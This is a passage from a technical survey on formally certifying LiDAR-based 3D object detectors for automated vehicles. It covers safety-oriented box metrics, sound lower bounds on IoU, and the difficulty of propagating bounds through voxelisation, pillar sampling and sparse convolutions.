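Containing the whole labelled box may be more than safety requires. A LiDAR behind a car sees little of its front end, so the detector must guess the length. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *USC*, require only that the predicted box fully cover the object as seen from the automated vehicle. They project both boxes onto an image plane and check that the predicted outline encloses the true one. Because a large box far behind the car could also pass this test, they add two conditions in the bird's-eye view. The nearest point of the predicted box must be no farther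 from the vehicle than the nearest point of the object, and the sides of the two boxes that face the vehicle must not cross.

The shifted box from the IoU example fails because it looks smaller than the car and its nearest point is too far away. The enlarged box passes. A box that is too short at the hidden far end can also pass, which is acceptable while following the car but could be a problem when overtaking it.

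Liao and colleagues also turn the conditions into a score between 0 and 1. The score is the share of the object's outline that the predicted box covers, multiplied by an average distance ratio for the nearest, leftmost and rightmost points. It is useful for ranking detectors, but the pass-or-fail conditions are clearer and better suited to a guarantee. If the bumper is 10 m away and the box puts it at 10.5 m, the ratio for the nearest point is still 0.95. At 50 m, the same half-metre error gives 0.99.

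Deng and colleagues measure the error in metres instead. They draw one line through the vehicle in its direction of travel and another at right angles to it. The support distance is the shortest distance from any point on the object's boundary to one of these lines. The support distance error (SDE) is

SDE = true support distance − predicted support distance.

A positive error means the predicted shape protrudes towards the vehicle, and a negative one means part of the object is uncovered. The summary figure is the larger of the two absolute errors, and a detection counts as correct if this is below 20 cm. In the collision test, this figure averaged 11 cm when the detector was right about the collision and 16 cm when it was wrong. IoU showed no such difference.

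The sign of the error matters for safety, but the absolute value discards it. The shifted box has a lengthwise error of −0.5 m and the enlarged box has an error of +0.5 m, so both fail the 20 cm test. A specification could set separate limits, for example at most 10 cm of the object uncovered and at most 50 cm of the box protruding.

| Condition | Box 0.5 m too far away | Box 0.5 m too large on every side |
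|---|---|---|
| IoU above 0.7 | Pass (0.80) | Fail (0.53) |
| Centre within 1 m | Pass (0.5 m) | Pass (0 m) |
| Box contains the car | Fail | Pass |
| Box covers the car as seen from the vehicle | Fail | Pass |
| Absolute SDE below 0.2 m | Fail (0.5 m) | Fail (0.5 m) |
| SDE between −0.1 and +0.5 m | Fail (−0.5 m) | Pass (+0.5 m) |

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *EC-IoU*, take a softer approach by giving more weight to the parts of an object closest to the vehicle. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) describes the same measure and notes that it takes little more computation than ordinary IoU. The measure may well help with training, but a threshold on weighted overlap does not specify how many centimetres off the bumper may be.

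The choice of measure can change which detector scores best. PointPillars scored well below PV-RCNN, a more elaborate detector, on average precision based on IoU (0.720 against 0.797). When Deng and colleagues used SDE and gave nearby objects more weight, PointPillars scored slightly higher (0.817 against 0.808).

There is less evidence that such measures make driving safer. In simulations with automatic emergency braking, Liao and colleagues found that their score for spatial coverage tracked collision rates better than existing measures did. But Ceccarelli and Montecchi caution that little evidence yet shows that singling out the most relevant objects improves driving safety. The geometric argument for covering the near side of a car is strong regardless, and stronger than the argument for a particular critical area or weighting.

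### Stability and correctness

All of these conditions compare the detector's output with a label. A certificate can also compare it with the detector's output on the unmodified sweep. This property, called stability, needs no label, so a vehicle could in principle check it while driving. However, a stable output can still be wrong, for example when the detector misses a pedestrian in the original sweep and in every changed one.

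Certifying correctness against a label avoids this problem, but only for recorded sweeps that people have annotated. Certified accuracy on a test set therefore proves nothing about the sweep the vehicle is processing now.

The two kinds of result can be combined. If a box is 0.3 m from the label on the original sweep and a stability proof limits its movement to 0.2 m, it stays within 0.5 m of the label for every changed sweep. IoU can be handled similarly because 1 − IoU satisfies the triangle inequality, as distance does. If the original box has an IoU of 0.9 with the label, and every changed box has an IoU of at least 0.8 with the original, then every changed box has an IoU of at least 0.7 with the label.

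Labels also contain errors. When Deng and colleagues compared the labelled boxes with surfaces assembled from many sweeps, the average SDE was 6 cm for objects within 5 m and 13 cm at 20 to 40 m, partly because boxes do not fit the rounded corners of cars. A tolerance of 2 cm would therefore be stricter than the labels are accurate. The detector they studied, PV-RCNN, had an average error of 21 cm at 20 to 40 m on unmodified sweeps, so its error on a typical object at that range would exceed a 20 cm limit even without a perturbation.

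### False alarms

For self-driving vehicles, Cheng treats only missed objects as a safety issue and false detections as a performance issue. For driver assistance such as automatic emergency braking, Cheng reverses the priority, because the driver can still notice a missed object, while a false detection may cause a rear-end collision.

That distinction seems too sharp. Deng and colleagues, who work on self-driving cars, warn that even a protruding box around a real object can make the planner brake suddenly and cause a collision from behind. Braking hard on a motorway for an object that doesn't exist is also dangerous. But a false detection behind a wall may have no effect, so it would make sense to require a proof against false alarms mainly along the planned path.

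Safety margins that guard against missed objects can cause false alarms. Suppose the same 4.5 m car is centred in the next lane, which is 3.5 m wide, so that its side is 0.85 m from the lane marking. With the 10° limit, the predicted box may stick out on that side even before the safety margin is added. In the worst case, the enlarged box reaches about 1.1 m beyond the car and into the automated vehicle's lane. With the 2° limit, it reaches only about half a metre and stays in its own lane.

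A reasonable specification would therefore have two parts, both of which must hold for every changed sweep x′ in the perturbation set:

- For every labelled object G_i in the critical area, there exists a reported box D_j of a suitable class such that D_j, enlarged by the planner's margin, contains G_i.
- For every reported box D_j that touches the planned path, there exists a labelled object G_i such that G_i, enlarged by a set amount, contains D_j.

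The amount in the second part limits how far a box may protrude, which rules out the street-sized box. The two parts can use different perturbation sets. For example, the first could allow more deletions and the second fewer additions, as long as the two budgets together stay within the limit set by the object's point count.

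## From bounds on box parameters to a guaranteed overlap

Bound propagation and randomized smoothing can both produce an interval for each number that describes a box. Most published verifiers still check IoU, despite its weaknesses as a safety property, so a proof also needs a lower bound on the IoU of every box that the intervals allow. This bound is sound if no allowed box has a lower IoU, but a sound bound can still be far below the true minimum.

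### Why simple bounds are loose

Suppose a car is 4.5 m long, its predicted centre is off by up to 0.3 m along its length, and its predicted length is between 4.3 and 4.7 m. Ignoring width and height for now, the worst case is the shortest box shifted by 0.3 m. This box and the car overlap by 4.1 m and together cover 4.7 m, so the true worst-case IoU is 4.1/4.7 ≈ 0.87.

The simplest method bounds the intersection and the union separately. The shortest box, at 4.3 m, gives the smallest intersection, 4.1 m, and the longest, at 4.7 m, gives the largest union, 4.9 m. Dividing 4.1 by 4.9 gives a lower bound on the overlap of about 0.84. This bound is sound but loose, because it combines values from two boxes of different lengths.

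Plain interval arithmetic on the union formula gives a looser bound. The union is the true length plus the predicted length minus the intersection, so the arithmetic combines the longest box with the smallest intersection, which gives 4.5 + 4.7 − 4.1 = 5.1 m. The bound falls to 4.1 / 5.1 = 0.80. These two extremes can't occur together, because a 4.7 m box shares at least 4.3 m with the car.

### VerifIoU and the edges of a box

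*Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways to compute the bound for boxes in camera images. An existing verifier first computes an interval for the position of each of the box's four edges. The paper's method, later published under the name VerifIoU, then turns these intervals into bounds on IoU.

The first scheme, Vanilla_IoU, applies interval arithmetic to every operation in the IoU formula. The second, Optimal_IoU, uses the fact that, as long as the boxes overlap, moving one edge towards the matching edge of the true box raises the IoU, wherever the other edges are. The worst box therefore has each edge at one end of its interval, which leaves 16 boxes to check. The lowest IoU among them is the exact minimum for the given edge intervals.

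Cohen and colleagues tested both schemes on a small network that locates the runway in images of an aircraft's approach to Reykjavík's domestic airport. The table shows the share of boxes that each scheme certified at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Perturbation | Size | Vanilla_IoU | Optimal_IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in every pixel | 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| Noise in every pixel | 0.0008 | 0% | 27.8% |
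| Brightness | 0.004 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Brightness | 0.008 | 11.1% | 66.7% |
| Contrast | 0.01 | 69.1% | 82.5% |
| Contrast | 0.03 | 13.4% | 38.1% |

The better scheme adds almost nothing to the total computing time, because the first step takes far longer. But it cannot make up for loose edge intervals. These results use CROWN, a method that tracks linear bounds through the network. With a faster but looser variant, the 97.2% in the first row drops to 8.3%. The perturbations are also tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, noise of 0.0004 is about a tenth of a grey level in an 8-bit image.

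### Centres, sizes and logarithms

Optimal_IoU is exact only if the edges can move independently. LiDAR detectors usually output a centre and a size, so the positions of opposite edges are linked. In the running example, each end of the box can be off by up to 0.4 m. Optimal_IoU therefore allows for a box that is 0.4 m short at both ends, which makes it 3.7 m long, although the predicted length never falls below 4.3 m.

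Brückner, Mercado and colleagues (2026), in *IoUCert*, solve this problem by keeping the limits on centre and size. In terms of the two ends a and b of the box, the example's limits are

−0.6 ≤ a + b ≤ 0.6 and 4.3 ≤ b − a ≤ 4.7,

with the car's true centre at zero. The method lists the points where IoU can reach its minimum or maximum within such limits, at most 13 for each direction of an image, and checks all 169 combinations. The result is exact for the given intervals.

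| Method | Lower bound on IoU in the example |
|---|---|
| Vanilla_IoU on the two ends | 0.61 |
| Interval arithmetic on the union formula | 0.80 |
| Optimal_IoU on the two ends | 0.82 |
| Smallest intersection over largest union | 0.84 |
| IoUCert on centre and length | 0.87 |

Tighter bounds made little difference to the final results, however. On SSD, an image detector with 11 million parameters, IoUCert's IoU intervals were less than half as wide as those from Cohen and colleagues' method. But when Brückner and colleagues ran both methods inside the same verifier, it proved about as much in about the same time with either one. For brightness changes of up to 0.05, the average time was 405 seconds with the tighter bounds and 390 with the looser ones. The verifier splits difficult cases into smaller ones, which narrows the intervals anyway. A method that computes its intervals only once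 cannot make up for looser bounds this way.

In that brightness test, IoUCert proved robustness for 45 of 50 runway images, each containing a single object. However, *LipSSD* (2026) describes formal verification of IoU as not yet applicable to large models and datasets. *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) handles larger networks by estimating the output intervals from random samples and using a solver to find the smallest IoU within them. These intervals may not cover the outputs for a small share of the perturbed inputs, so the result is not a certificate.

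Many detectors, including Cheng's version of PIXOR, output the logarithm of a box's size. Because the exponential function is increasing, applying it to the two ends of the logarithm's interval gives the exact range of sizes. Replacing the function with straight-line bounds, as many verifiers do, would widen that range.

Logarithms also make the error proportional to the size of the vehicle. If the natural logarithm of the length is off by up to 0.1, the predicted length is between 4.07 and 4.97 m for a 4.5 m car and between 10.9 and 13.3 m for a 12 m bus. If everything else is correct, the IoU is at least e^−0.1, or 0.90, for both vehicles. If length, width and height can all be off by this much, the worst IoU is e^−0.3, or 0.74. The base of the logarithm matters, because an error of 0.1 in a base-10 logarithm would allow a box 26% too long.

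### COMMIT's bound for 3D boxes

*COMMIT*, which obtains its intervals by adding random noise to the sensor data, extends the calculation to upright 3D boxes with a heading angle. Let h be the true height, V the true volume and G the true footprint, meaning the rectangle that the box covers on the ground. The subscripts "min" and "max" mark the ends of the intervals for the predicted length l, width w and height. The theorem states that

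IoU ≥ h₁ (l_min w_min − |S_min \ G|) / [V + l_max w_max h_max − h₂ (l_max w_max − |S_max \ G|)].

Here h₁ and h₂ are bounds on the overlap in height, S_min and S_max are regions that contain every possible footprint of the smallest and largest box, and |S \ G| is the area of S outside the true footprint.

The proof uses the fact that, for a given centre and heading, shrinking a box never increases its intersection with the true box, and enlarging it never decreases their union. The lower bound on intersection over union can therefore use the smallest sizes in the numerator and the largest in the denominator. Because the boxes turn only about the vertical axis, their shared volume is the height overlap times the footprint overlap area.

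Suppose the true box has height h, the predicted box has height h′, and their centres are a vertical distance d apart. Their vertical overlap is the smallest of h, h′ and (h + h′)/2 − d, or zero if that is negative. When d is as large as possible, the overlap is h₁ for the smallest possible h′ and h₂ for the largest.

For the footprint, COMMIT computes how far each corner can move in each ground direction as the centre and heading vary, which gives a rectangle around each corner. The convex hull of the four rectangles, the smallest convex shape that contains them all, contains every possible footprint. No footprint can have more area outside G than the hull does, so subtracting the hull's area outside G from the footprint's area gives a lower bound on the area the footprint shares with G.

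The union is the sum of the two volumes minus the intersection. A lower bound on the intersection for the largest box therefore gives an upper bound on the union.

Suppose the car from the running example is 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high. The predicted height lies between 1.4 and 1.6 m, the centre may be 0.1 m too high or too low, and the width, sideways position and heading are exact. Then h₁ is 1.35 m and h₂ is 1.45 m. For the shortest box, the hull sticks out 0.2 m at each end of the car, so the shared length is at least 4.3 − 0.4 = 3.9 m. For the longest box, the hull sticks out 0.4 m at each end, which again leaves 3.9 m. The shared footprint is at least 3.9 × 1.8 = 7.02 m², and the bound is

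1.35 × 7.02 / (12.15 + 13.54 − 1.45 × 7.02) = 0.61.

The true worst IoU is 0.77, so every box the intervals allow would meet the Waymo benchmark's threshold of 0.7. COMMIT's theorem could not prove this, mainly because the hull counts the overhang at both ends even though a box can slide only one way at a time.

### Heading errors

The hull is much looser when the heading is uncertain, especially for long vehicles. The next table assumes that every other parameter is exact.

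| Vehicle | Heading error | True worst IoU | COMMIT's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 4.5 × 1.8 m | Up to 2° | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Car, 4.5 × 1.8 m | Up to 10° | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| Bus, 12 × 2.5 m | Up to 2° | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Bus, 12 × 2.5 m | Up to 10° | 0.66 | 0.08 |

Part of the drop is real, because the ends of the bus are 6 m from its centre and a 10° turn moves them about 1 m sideways. But the hull covers turns to the left and right at once, which makes it 4.5 m wide.

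A simple fix is to divide the heading interval into pieces, compute the bound for each piece and keep the lowest. The result is still sound, and the detector does not have to run again. With pieces of 2°, the bound for errors of up to 10° rises from 0.34 to 0.77 for the car and from 0.08 to 0.62 for the bus.

Wraparound causes a different problem, because COMMIT treats the heading as an ordinary number between 0° and 360°. If a car's heading is close to zero, some noisy copies may give 1° and others 359°. These headings differ by only 2°, but they are at opposite ends of the numerical scale. The interval can then run from 1° to 359°, which includes headings that would put the car sideways across the lane, so the bound on the overlap remains sound but falls to zero.

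For recorded sweeps, one solution is to measure the heading relative to the label, which puts the jump 180° from the true direction. A vehicle on the road has no label and would need another reference, which must stay the same for every input that the certificate covers. If only the overlap matters, headings that differ by 180° can also count as equal, because a box turned back to front covers the same space. Software that uses the heading to predict where a car will go still needs to distinguish the two directions.

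Detectors such as PIXOR avoid the jump by outputting the sine and cosine of the heading. The verifier then has to recover an angle from two intervals, and if both contain zero, the heading could be any angle.

### Bounding the outputs together

A separate interval for each parameter discards any link between the parameters. *From Decoupled to Coupled* shows how much these links can matter. Its network finds 23 keypoints on a parked airplane, and other software computes the airplane's position and orientation from them. A limit on the error in position and orientation allows some combinations of keypoint errors and rules out others.

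Suppose two keypoint errors may add up to at most 4 pixels. A method that checks each keypoint separately has to limit both errors to 2 pixels, so it rejects errors of 3 and 0 even though their sum is within the limit. The coupled method instead uses a set of shared variables to describe all the heatmaps the network might produce. A solver then looks for heatmaps that break the joint limit, and if none exist, the network is robust.

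The difference was large when the researchers added one object, such as a person or vehicle, next to the airplane. The loosest tolerance allowed rotation errors of 10° and position errors of 4 m in two directions and 20 m in the third.

| Tolerance | Verified separately | Verified jointly | Passed random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 47.5% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Half | 0% | 99.0% | 100% |
| One fifth | 0% | 71.6% | 100% |
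| One tenth | 0% | 10.3% | 88.7% |

Joint verification can take longer than separate checks. In the hardest setting, where the perturbation set mixed four images with objects overlapping the airplane, it averaged 253 seconds at half tolerance, compared with 78 for separate checks. It verified 46.8% of the cases, while separate checks verified none.

Box detectors could benefit in a similar way. Cheng's specification gives each output its own tolerance, so a box whose centre is 1 cm over the limit fails even if its heading is perfect. IoU depends on all the parameters together, but its bounds are usually computed from a separate interval for each parameter.

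Suppose a detector always places the near bumper of a 4.5 m car correctly but predicts a length anywhere between 4.1 and 4.9 m. The predicted centre then shifts with the length, by up to 0.2 m either way. Separate intervals for length and centre also allow a 4.1 m box with its centre 0.2 m too far away, which would put the near end 0.4 m behind the real bumper. The detector never produces this box. The lower bound on IoU along the car's length is 0.91 whether or not the proof accounts for the link between length and centre, because IoU does not depend on which end of the box is 0.4 m short. But accounting for the link reduces the upper bound on the error at the near bumper from 0.4 m to zero.

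A verifier could capture this by treating the position of the near end as an extra output and bounding it directly. With smoothing, the detector would compute the near end for each noisy copy and take the median of those values, instead of combining separate medians for the centre and the length.

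## Carrying bounds through voxels and sparse convolutions

Bound propagation has to follow every permitted position of every LiDAR point through the detector to get intervals for a box's centre, size and heading. The detector's early stages make this harder than it is for images. *PointPillars* (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) describes these stages in enough detail to work out what a sound bound would need at each one.

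### Points that change cells

A detector assigns a point to a grid cell by dividing its position by the cell width and rounding down. For a coordinate x, a grid that starts at x₀ and cells of width s, the cell number is

k = ⌊(x − x₀) / s⌋.

This function jumps at every border between cells. If a point moves a fraction of a millimetre across a border, the features of both cells can change sharply.

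Many points are close enough to a border for this to matter. Suppose each point can move by up to 1 cm along each axis, and the points are spread evenly within their cells. In a 10 cm voxel, only points in the central 8 cm cube are certain to stay, so 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, could change voxel. With the 16 cm pillars that Lang and colleagues use, only horizontal movement can change a point's pillar, so the share is 1 − (14/16)², or about 23%. For Autoware's 32 cm cells, it is 12%.

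Checking every possible assignment of points to pillars is infeasible for a whole sweep. With 16 cm pillars, about 8,000 of the 34,000 points in an average nuScenes frame could move to a different pillar. Each of these points has at least two options, so there are at least 2^8,000 assignments.

Merging the options into one interval avoids this explosion but loses a lot of precision. Suppose a point is 7.5 cm to the right of its pillar's centre and 0.5 cm from the right-hand border. If it moves 1 cm to the right, it enters the next pillar and is now 7.5 cm to the left of that pillar's centre. The detector uses this offset as an input. An interval that covers both cases has to run from −8 to 8 cm, the full width of a pillar, although the point can only move within a range of 2 cm.

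A better approach would list, for each pillar, the points that must be in it and the points that might be. The point in the example would be on the "might" list of both pillars, with an offset of 6.5 to 8 cm in one and −8 to −7.5 cm in the other. These intervals are narrow, but the verifier treats the two lists independently, so it also allows for the point being in both pillars or in neither. A proof about small shifts then has to hold even if every point near a border disappears. For a distant car with 20 points, that means losing about five of them. The verifier could avoid this for a few important points by checking each possible pillar as a separate case, but every such point at least doubles the work.

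A point almost exactly on a cell border may land in either cell, depending on how the software rounds. Ladner and colleagues describe a similar problem in VNN-COMP 2026, where an input very close to the limit of a property can pass or fail depending on the details of the computation. Widening each point's range by a tenth of a millimetre would be more than enough to cover this. The existing tool PyRAT already accounts for rounding errors and, as Kaulen and colleagues note, can bound rounding down. Bounding this step gives a range of cell numbers, but a verifier still has to work out what each cell contains.

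### Limits on points and pillars

Detectors also limit how much data they accept. Lang and colleagues allow at most 12,000 non-empty pillars and 100 points per pillar. If a sweep exceeds either limit, the software keeps a random sample, so two runs on the same sweep can give different boxes. A certificate would have to hold for every possible sample as well as every perturbation. A pillar with 120 points has about 3 × 10²² possible samples of 100.

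The detector uses only the largest value of each feature among the points in a pillar. Sampling removes at most 20 of the 120 points, so at least one of the 21 points with the highest values must remain. The 21st-highest value is therefore a sound lower bound, and the highest value is a sound upper bound. If the points' values are uncertain, the same rule works with their lower and upper bounds. The bounds are loose when only one or two points have high values.

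The limit on pillars is easier to handle. A typical sweep in Lang and colleagues' setting fills 6,000 to 9,000 pillars. A verifier can count all the pillars that might contain a point, and the limit never takes effect if there are no more than 12,000. An attacker would have to place points in at least 3,000 empty pillars before the detector discarded any real ones. The simplest remedy for both limits is to raise them until no sweep in the perturbation set can reach them, but this takes more memory.

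When a pillar has fewer than 100 points, the software fills the remaining rows with zeros. Unless it masks these rows, they pass through the network like real points and can supply a feature's largest value, so a sound bound has to include them.

### Inside a pillar

The network that summarises each pillar applies one linear layer to the nine numbers that describe each point, rescales the results, replaces negative values with zero and takes the maximum of each feature over all the points in the pillar. The rescaling uses fixed numbers after training, so it can be treated as part of the linear layer.

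The two lists give bounds on the maximum. The lower bound is the highest lower bound among the points that must be in the pillar, and the upper bound is the highest upper bound among all the points that might be. Suppose two points that must be there give values of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.6 to 0.7, and a third that might be there gives 0.9 to 1.0. The maximum then lies between 0.6 and 1.0. If no point is certain to be in the pillar, it could be empty, so the lower bound is zero.

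The nine inputs are harder to bound than the network, because three of them give the point's position relative to the average of all the points in the pillar. When a new point enters the pillar, it moves that average and changes the inputs of every other point. Suppose four points are 6 cm to the left of the pillar's centre and a fifth enters at the right-hand border, 8 cm from the centre. The average moves by 2.8 cm, even though no point has moved by more than 1 cm.

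Leaving out these relative positions would make a proof easier and may make the detector more robust. *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (2022) reports that the relative positions made PointPillars more vulnerable to an attack that shifts points. Given only absolute coordinates and intensity, PointPillars kept 64.25% of its mAP under shifts of up to 10 cm, about as much as ordinary voxel detectors. Changing the width of the pillars did not help. However, Chandorkar and colleagues found their pillar-based detectors strongly robust to shifted points, and blamed the coarse cells for the detectors' weakness to added points. The evidence from attacks is therefore mixed on whether pillars are safer than voxels.

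The bounds on the maximum can be more precise if they keep track of how the result depends on its inputs. 3DCertify, from Lorenz and colleagues, improves on an earlier verifier called DeepPoly in this way. Suppose x₁ lies between −1 and 0.25, x₂ lies between 0 and 1, and y is the larger of the two. DeepPoly uses x₂ ≤ y ≤ 1. 3DCertify considers the cases where x₁ or x₂ is larger, finds the smallest convex shape that contains both, and obtains

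x₂ ≤ y ≤ 0.25 + 0.75x₂.

If x₂ is 0, the new upper bound on y is 0.25 instead of 1. Computing the shape takes exponentially longer as the number of inputs grows, so 3DCertify takes the maximum within groups of up to 10 values and then over the groups' results. In a test with 64 points, groups of 4, 8 and 12 all certified 93.5% of correctly classified objects, but the average time rose with group size from 56 to 119 seconds.

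The improvement is largest for medium-sized point clouds. For rotations within ±3°, it raised the certified share from 51.1% to 66.7% with 256 points, but by only 9 percentage points with 1,024. Pillars have an advantage here because each maximum covers at most 100 points, and 3DCertify still certified 81.1% with 128. But PointNet has only three layers after its maximum, while PointPillars has 16 convolutional layers in its main path alone, so its bounds can widen at many more steps.

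### Movements that all points share

When a loose mount turns the sensor, all the points move together. A verifier that gives each point its own interval ignores this and allows neighbouring points to move in opposite directions. 3DCertify instead expresses the position of every point as a nearly linear function of the same angle θ. It uses a Taylor approximation around the middle of the range, t:

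f(p, θ) = f(p, t) + (θ − t) f′(p, t) + R.

Here f(p, θ) is the rotated position of point p, f′ is its rate of change with the angle, and R is the approximation error. Interval arithmetic on the second derivative gives limits for R, and adding these limits to the linear part gives sound upper and lower bounds.

The error R is tiny for small rotations. For rotations within ±0.5°, a point 50 m straight ahead can move sideways by up to 44 cm in either direction, but R is less than 2 mm. For rotations within ±5° about each of two axes, Lorenz and colleagues certified 89.1% of correctly classified objects with linear bounds, which keep the points linked, compared with 6.5% with plain intervals. The Taylor method took about 0.1 seconds to bound the rotation of 300,000 points about one axis, while their more precise alternative took 25 minutes.

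Voxel assignment breaks these links again. The point 50 m away can move across a range of 87 cm, which covers six or seven pillars. But rotations about a single axis are easier to handle than independent shifts, because all the assignments depend on one angle. As the angle increases, points cross pillar borders one after another, and between crossings every point stays in its pillar. A verifier could therefore treat each interval between crossings as a separate case. A car with 100 points at this distance would produce about 550 crossings. The road and other nearby objects would add many more cases, but the total grows roughly in proportion to the number of points instead of exponentially.

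### Layers that multiply perturbed values

Some networks multiply two values that both depend on the input. PointNet's T-Nets do this when they compute a matrix from the points and then use it to transform them. Attention layers, found in detectors such as TransFusion, do something similar. Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022) handle such layers in 3DVerifier, a tool for PointNet classifiers. If x lies between l_x and u_x, and y between l_y and u_y, the product satisfies

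l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y ≤ xy ≤ u_y x + l_x y − l_x u_y.

The lower bound on xy follows from (x − l_x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0, and the upper bound from (x − l_x)(u_y − y) ≥ 0. If x lies between 1 and 3 and y between 2 and 4, then at x = 2 and y = 3 the bounds are 5 and 7, and the true product is 6. Plain interval arithmetic would give bounds of 2 and 12.

Mu and colleagues applied this to complete PointNets, including the T-Nets. The largest network had 13 layers and took 64 points as input, and a nine-layer version took 1,024. The tool was also faster than 3DCertify on networks without T-Nets. With nine layers, 64 points and average pooling, each step of its search for the largest safe shift took 9 seconds, compared with 92 for 3DCertify, and the certified shift was 29% larger.

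The results for networks with max pooling are less reliable. When no input is certain to be the largest, the published rule uses the input with the highest upper bound as an upper bound on the maximum. This bound can fail. For example, if x₁ lies between 0 and 1 and x₂ lies between 0.5 and 0.9, the rule uses x₁ as the upper bound, but x₁ can be 0 while x₂ is 0.9. Unless the software uses a different rule, its max-pooling results are not certificates. The average-pooling results don't have this problem.

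*PCV: A Point Cloud-Based Network Verifier* (Sarker, Ahmad and Dwyer, 2023) trained a PointNet on ten classes of objects and measured its accuracy on 908 test objects after adding noise and shifts designed to mislead it. Despite the paper's title, these experiments do not prove any bounds.

### Cells that may be active

In Lang and colleagues' setting, about 97% of the pillars contain no points. PointPillars fills these positions with zeros and runs ordinary 2D convolutions over the whole map. A 3D voxel grid has many more cells, so most voxel detectors use sparse convolutions instead. One common type computes an output wherever its window contains at least one active cell, so the active region grows from layer to layer. Submanifold convolution computes an output only if the central cell is active, so the active region stays the same.

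Skipping cells creates a second kind of jump. An ordinary convolutional layer usually adds a constant at every position, but a sparse layer leaves skipped cells at exactly zero. When a point enters an empty cell, the cell's output can therefore jump from zero to a value that includes this constant and contributions from neighbouring cells.

A verifier could divide the cells into three groups: certainly active, certainly empty and uncertain. Ordinary bounds work for the active cells, and the empty ones stay at zero. For an uncertain cell, the verifier can extend the interval to include zero. If the layer would output between 0.8 and 1.0 when the cell is active, the interval becomes 0 to 1.0. This is sound, but the interval includes values such as 0.5 that the cell can never produce, and later layers propagate them.

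A more precise method would multiply each uncertain cell's output by a switch that is either 0 or 1. The bounds for products then apply, and the verifier can split difficult cases by fixing a switch at 0 or 1. The switches could also encode the fact that a moving point must be in one cell or another, which separate intervals cannot express.

The number of uncertain cells depends on how many points each cell holds, because a cell can become empty only if all its points are close enough to a border to leave. The table shows how often this is the case for shifts of up to 1 cm, again with evenly spread points.

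| Points in the cell | 10 cm voxel might become empty | 16 cm pillar might become empty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 23% |
| 2 | 24% | 5% |
| 3 | 12% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 2.8% | 0.07% |

The true shares can be higher because real points often lie along flat surfaces, and a whole car door may be close to one border. Still, cells on nearby objects usually contain enough points to stay active, while distant objects may consist largely of uncertain cells. Empty cells next to points near a border are also uncertain. Submanifold convolutions would be better for a detector designed for proofs, because the set of uncertain cells doesn't grow between layers.

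No published verifier appears to bound sparse convolutions whose set of active cells changes, or to cover a complete LiDAR detector. The closest result is for dense 3D convolutions, which compute every cell. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) verified a classifier for four-frame videos of handwritten digits. Its method represents a set of inputs as a central video plus weighted combinations of other arrays, with linear limits on the weights. It proved the classifier robust on 7 of 10 videos at each of three noise levels and left three undecided, taking about 36 seconds per video. Each video has a few thousand pixel values, whereas PIXOR's standard input grid has about 20 million cells.

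### How far deterministic methods reach

Size is a serious obstacle to certifying detectors in general. Liu and colleagues estimate that even basic bound propagation could need more than 5,000 GB of memory for a full YOLO network with 640-by-640-pixel colour images. The figure is plausible because such an image has 1.2 million input values, and linear bounds may need a coefficient for every pairing of an input value with a value inside the network. For a layer with a million values, the coefficients would take up about 4,900 GB at 4 bytes each.

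The 2025 and 2026 verification competitions worked on a far smaller scale. Each tool could use either a GPU with up to 24 GB of memory or a machine with 256 GB of RAM and no GPU. The proofs in a benchmark could take at most six hours in total, so a LiDAR benchmark might contain six sweeps with an hour for each. The winner in both years, α,β-CROWN, supports convolutions, pooling and transformers, but its description does not mention sparse convolutions. The 2026 edition introduced a more expressive specification language that allows nonlinear formulas and several networks in one property, which should make it easier to write conditions about boxes.

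Sound proofs for image detectors also cover only fairly small networks, such as the five- and six-layer ones that Elboher and colleagues used. For TinyYOLO, a compact version of YOLO, Tumlin and colleagues estimated the range of outputs from samples instead of computing sound bounds. Their method took about two minutes for each of three properties, but the estimated range may miss some possible outputs.

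LiDAR detectors may need less memory than these figures suggest, because each output depends on only part of the sweep. In PointPillars' car network, the convolutions combine information from a patch 147 pillars wide, or about 23.5 m. With 97% of the pillars empty, about 650 in the patch are occupied. If each holds ten points, there are 19,500 coordinates to track. By the same calculation as for YOLO, the linear bounds for a layer in the first block of convolutions would take about 27 GB. This rough estimate ignores the extra cases from voxel assignment, but it suggests that a proof about one object need not require thousands of gigabytes.

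Loose bounds are probably the harder problem. When Lorenz and colleagues allowed every point of a 64-point object to shift independently by about 1% of the object's size, 3DCertify could not certify any object for a normally trained PointNet. Training with interval bounds raised the share of correctly classified objects that could be certified to 91.4%, but lowered the network's accuracy from 85.7% to 77.6%. PointNet is much simpler than a street-scene detector, so a standard CenterPoint would probably have almost no certifiable detections under such shifts. Training for certification seems unavoidable, and it would have to work across all the stages above.

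### Starting from perturbed features

Cheng avoids most of these problems by starting the proof close to the end of the network. The method keeps the main part of a trained PIXOR fixed and gives the critical area near the vehicle its own copy of the detection head. Three layers before the output, training replaces each feature value v with the interval from v − ξ to v + ξ. The remaining layers propagate these intervals to produce a range for every output.

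A loss function then compares the ranges with the labels. At a position with a vehicle, the loss is zero if the lowest possible detection probability is above the threshold and both ends of each of the other six ranges are within tolerance of the label. At an empty position, the loss is zero if the highest possible probability is below the threshold. The tolerances make a loss of zero possible, whereas ordinary training almost never reaches it because it penalises every difference from the label.

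Let g_m(x) be the value of feature m for a sweep x. If the loss at a position is zero for a labelled training sweep x, the guarantee there covers every sweep x′ such that

|g_m(x′) − g_m(x)| ≤ ξ for every feature m.

For every such x′, the detector still finds the vehicle and keeps the box parameters within tolerance. Cheng's containment lemma then turns the tolerances into a safety margin around the box. The method needs little compute because the intervals pass through only a few layers. Training for the 30-by-30 m critical area fit on one GPU with 11 GB of memory.

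The experiment is preliminary. With ξ = 0.001 and a tolerance of 0.01 for each box parameter, Cheng found that some models already had a loss of zero after ordinary training. This makes it hard to tell whether the special training improves anything.

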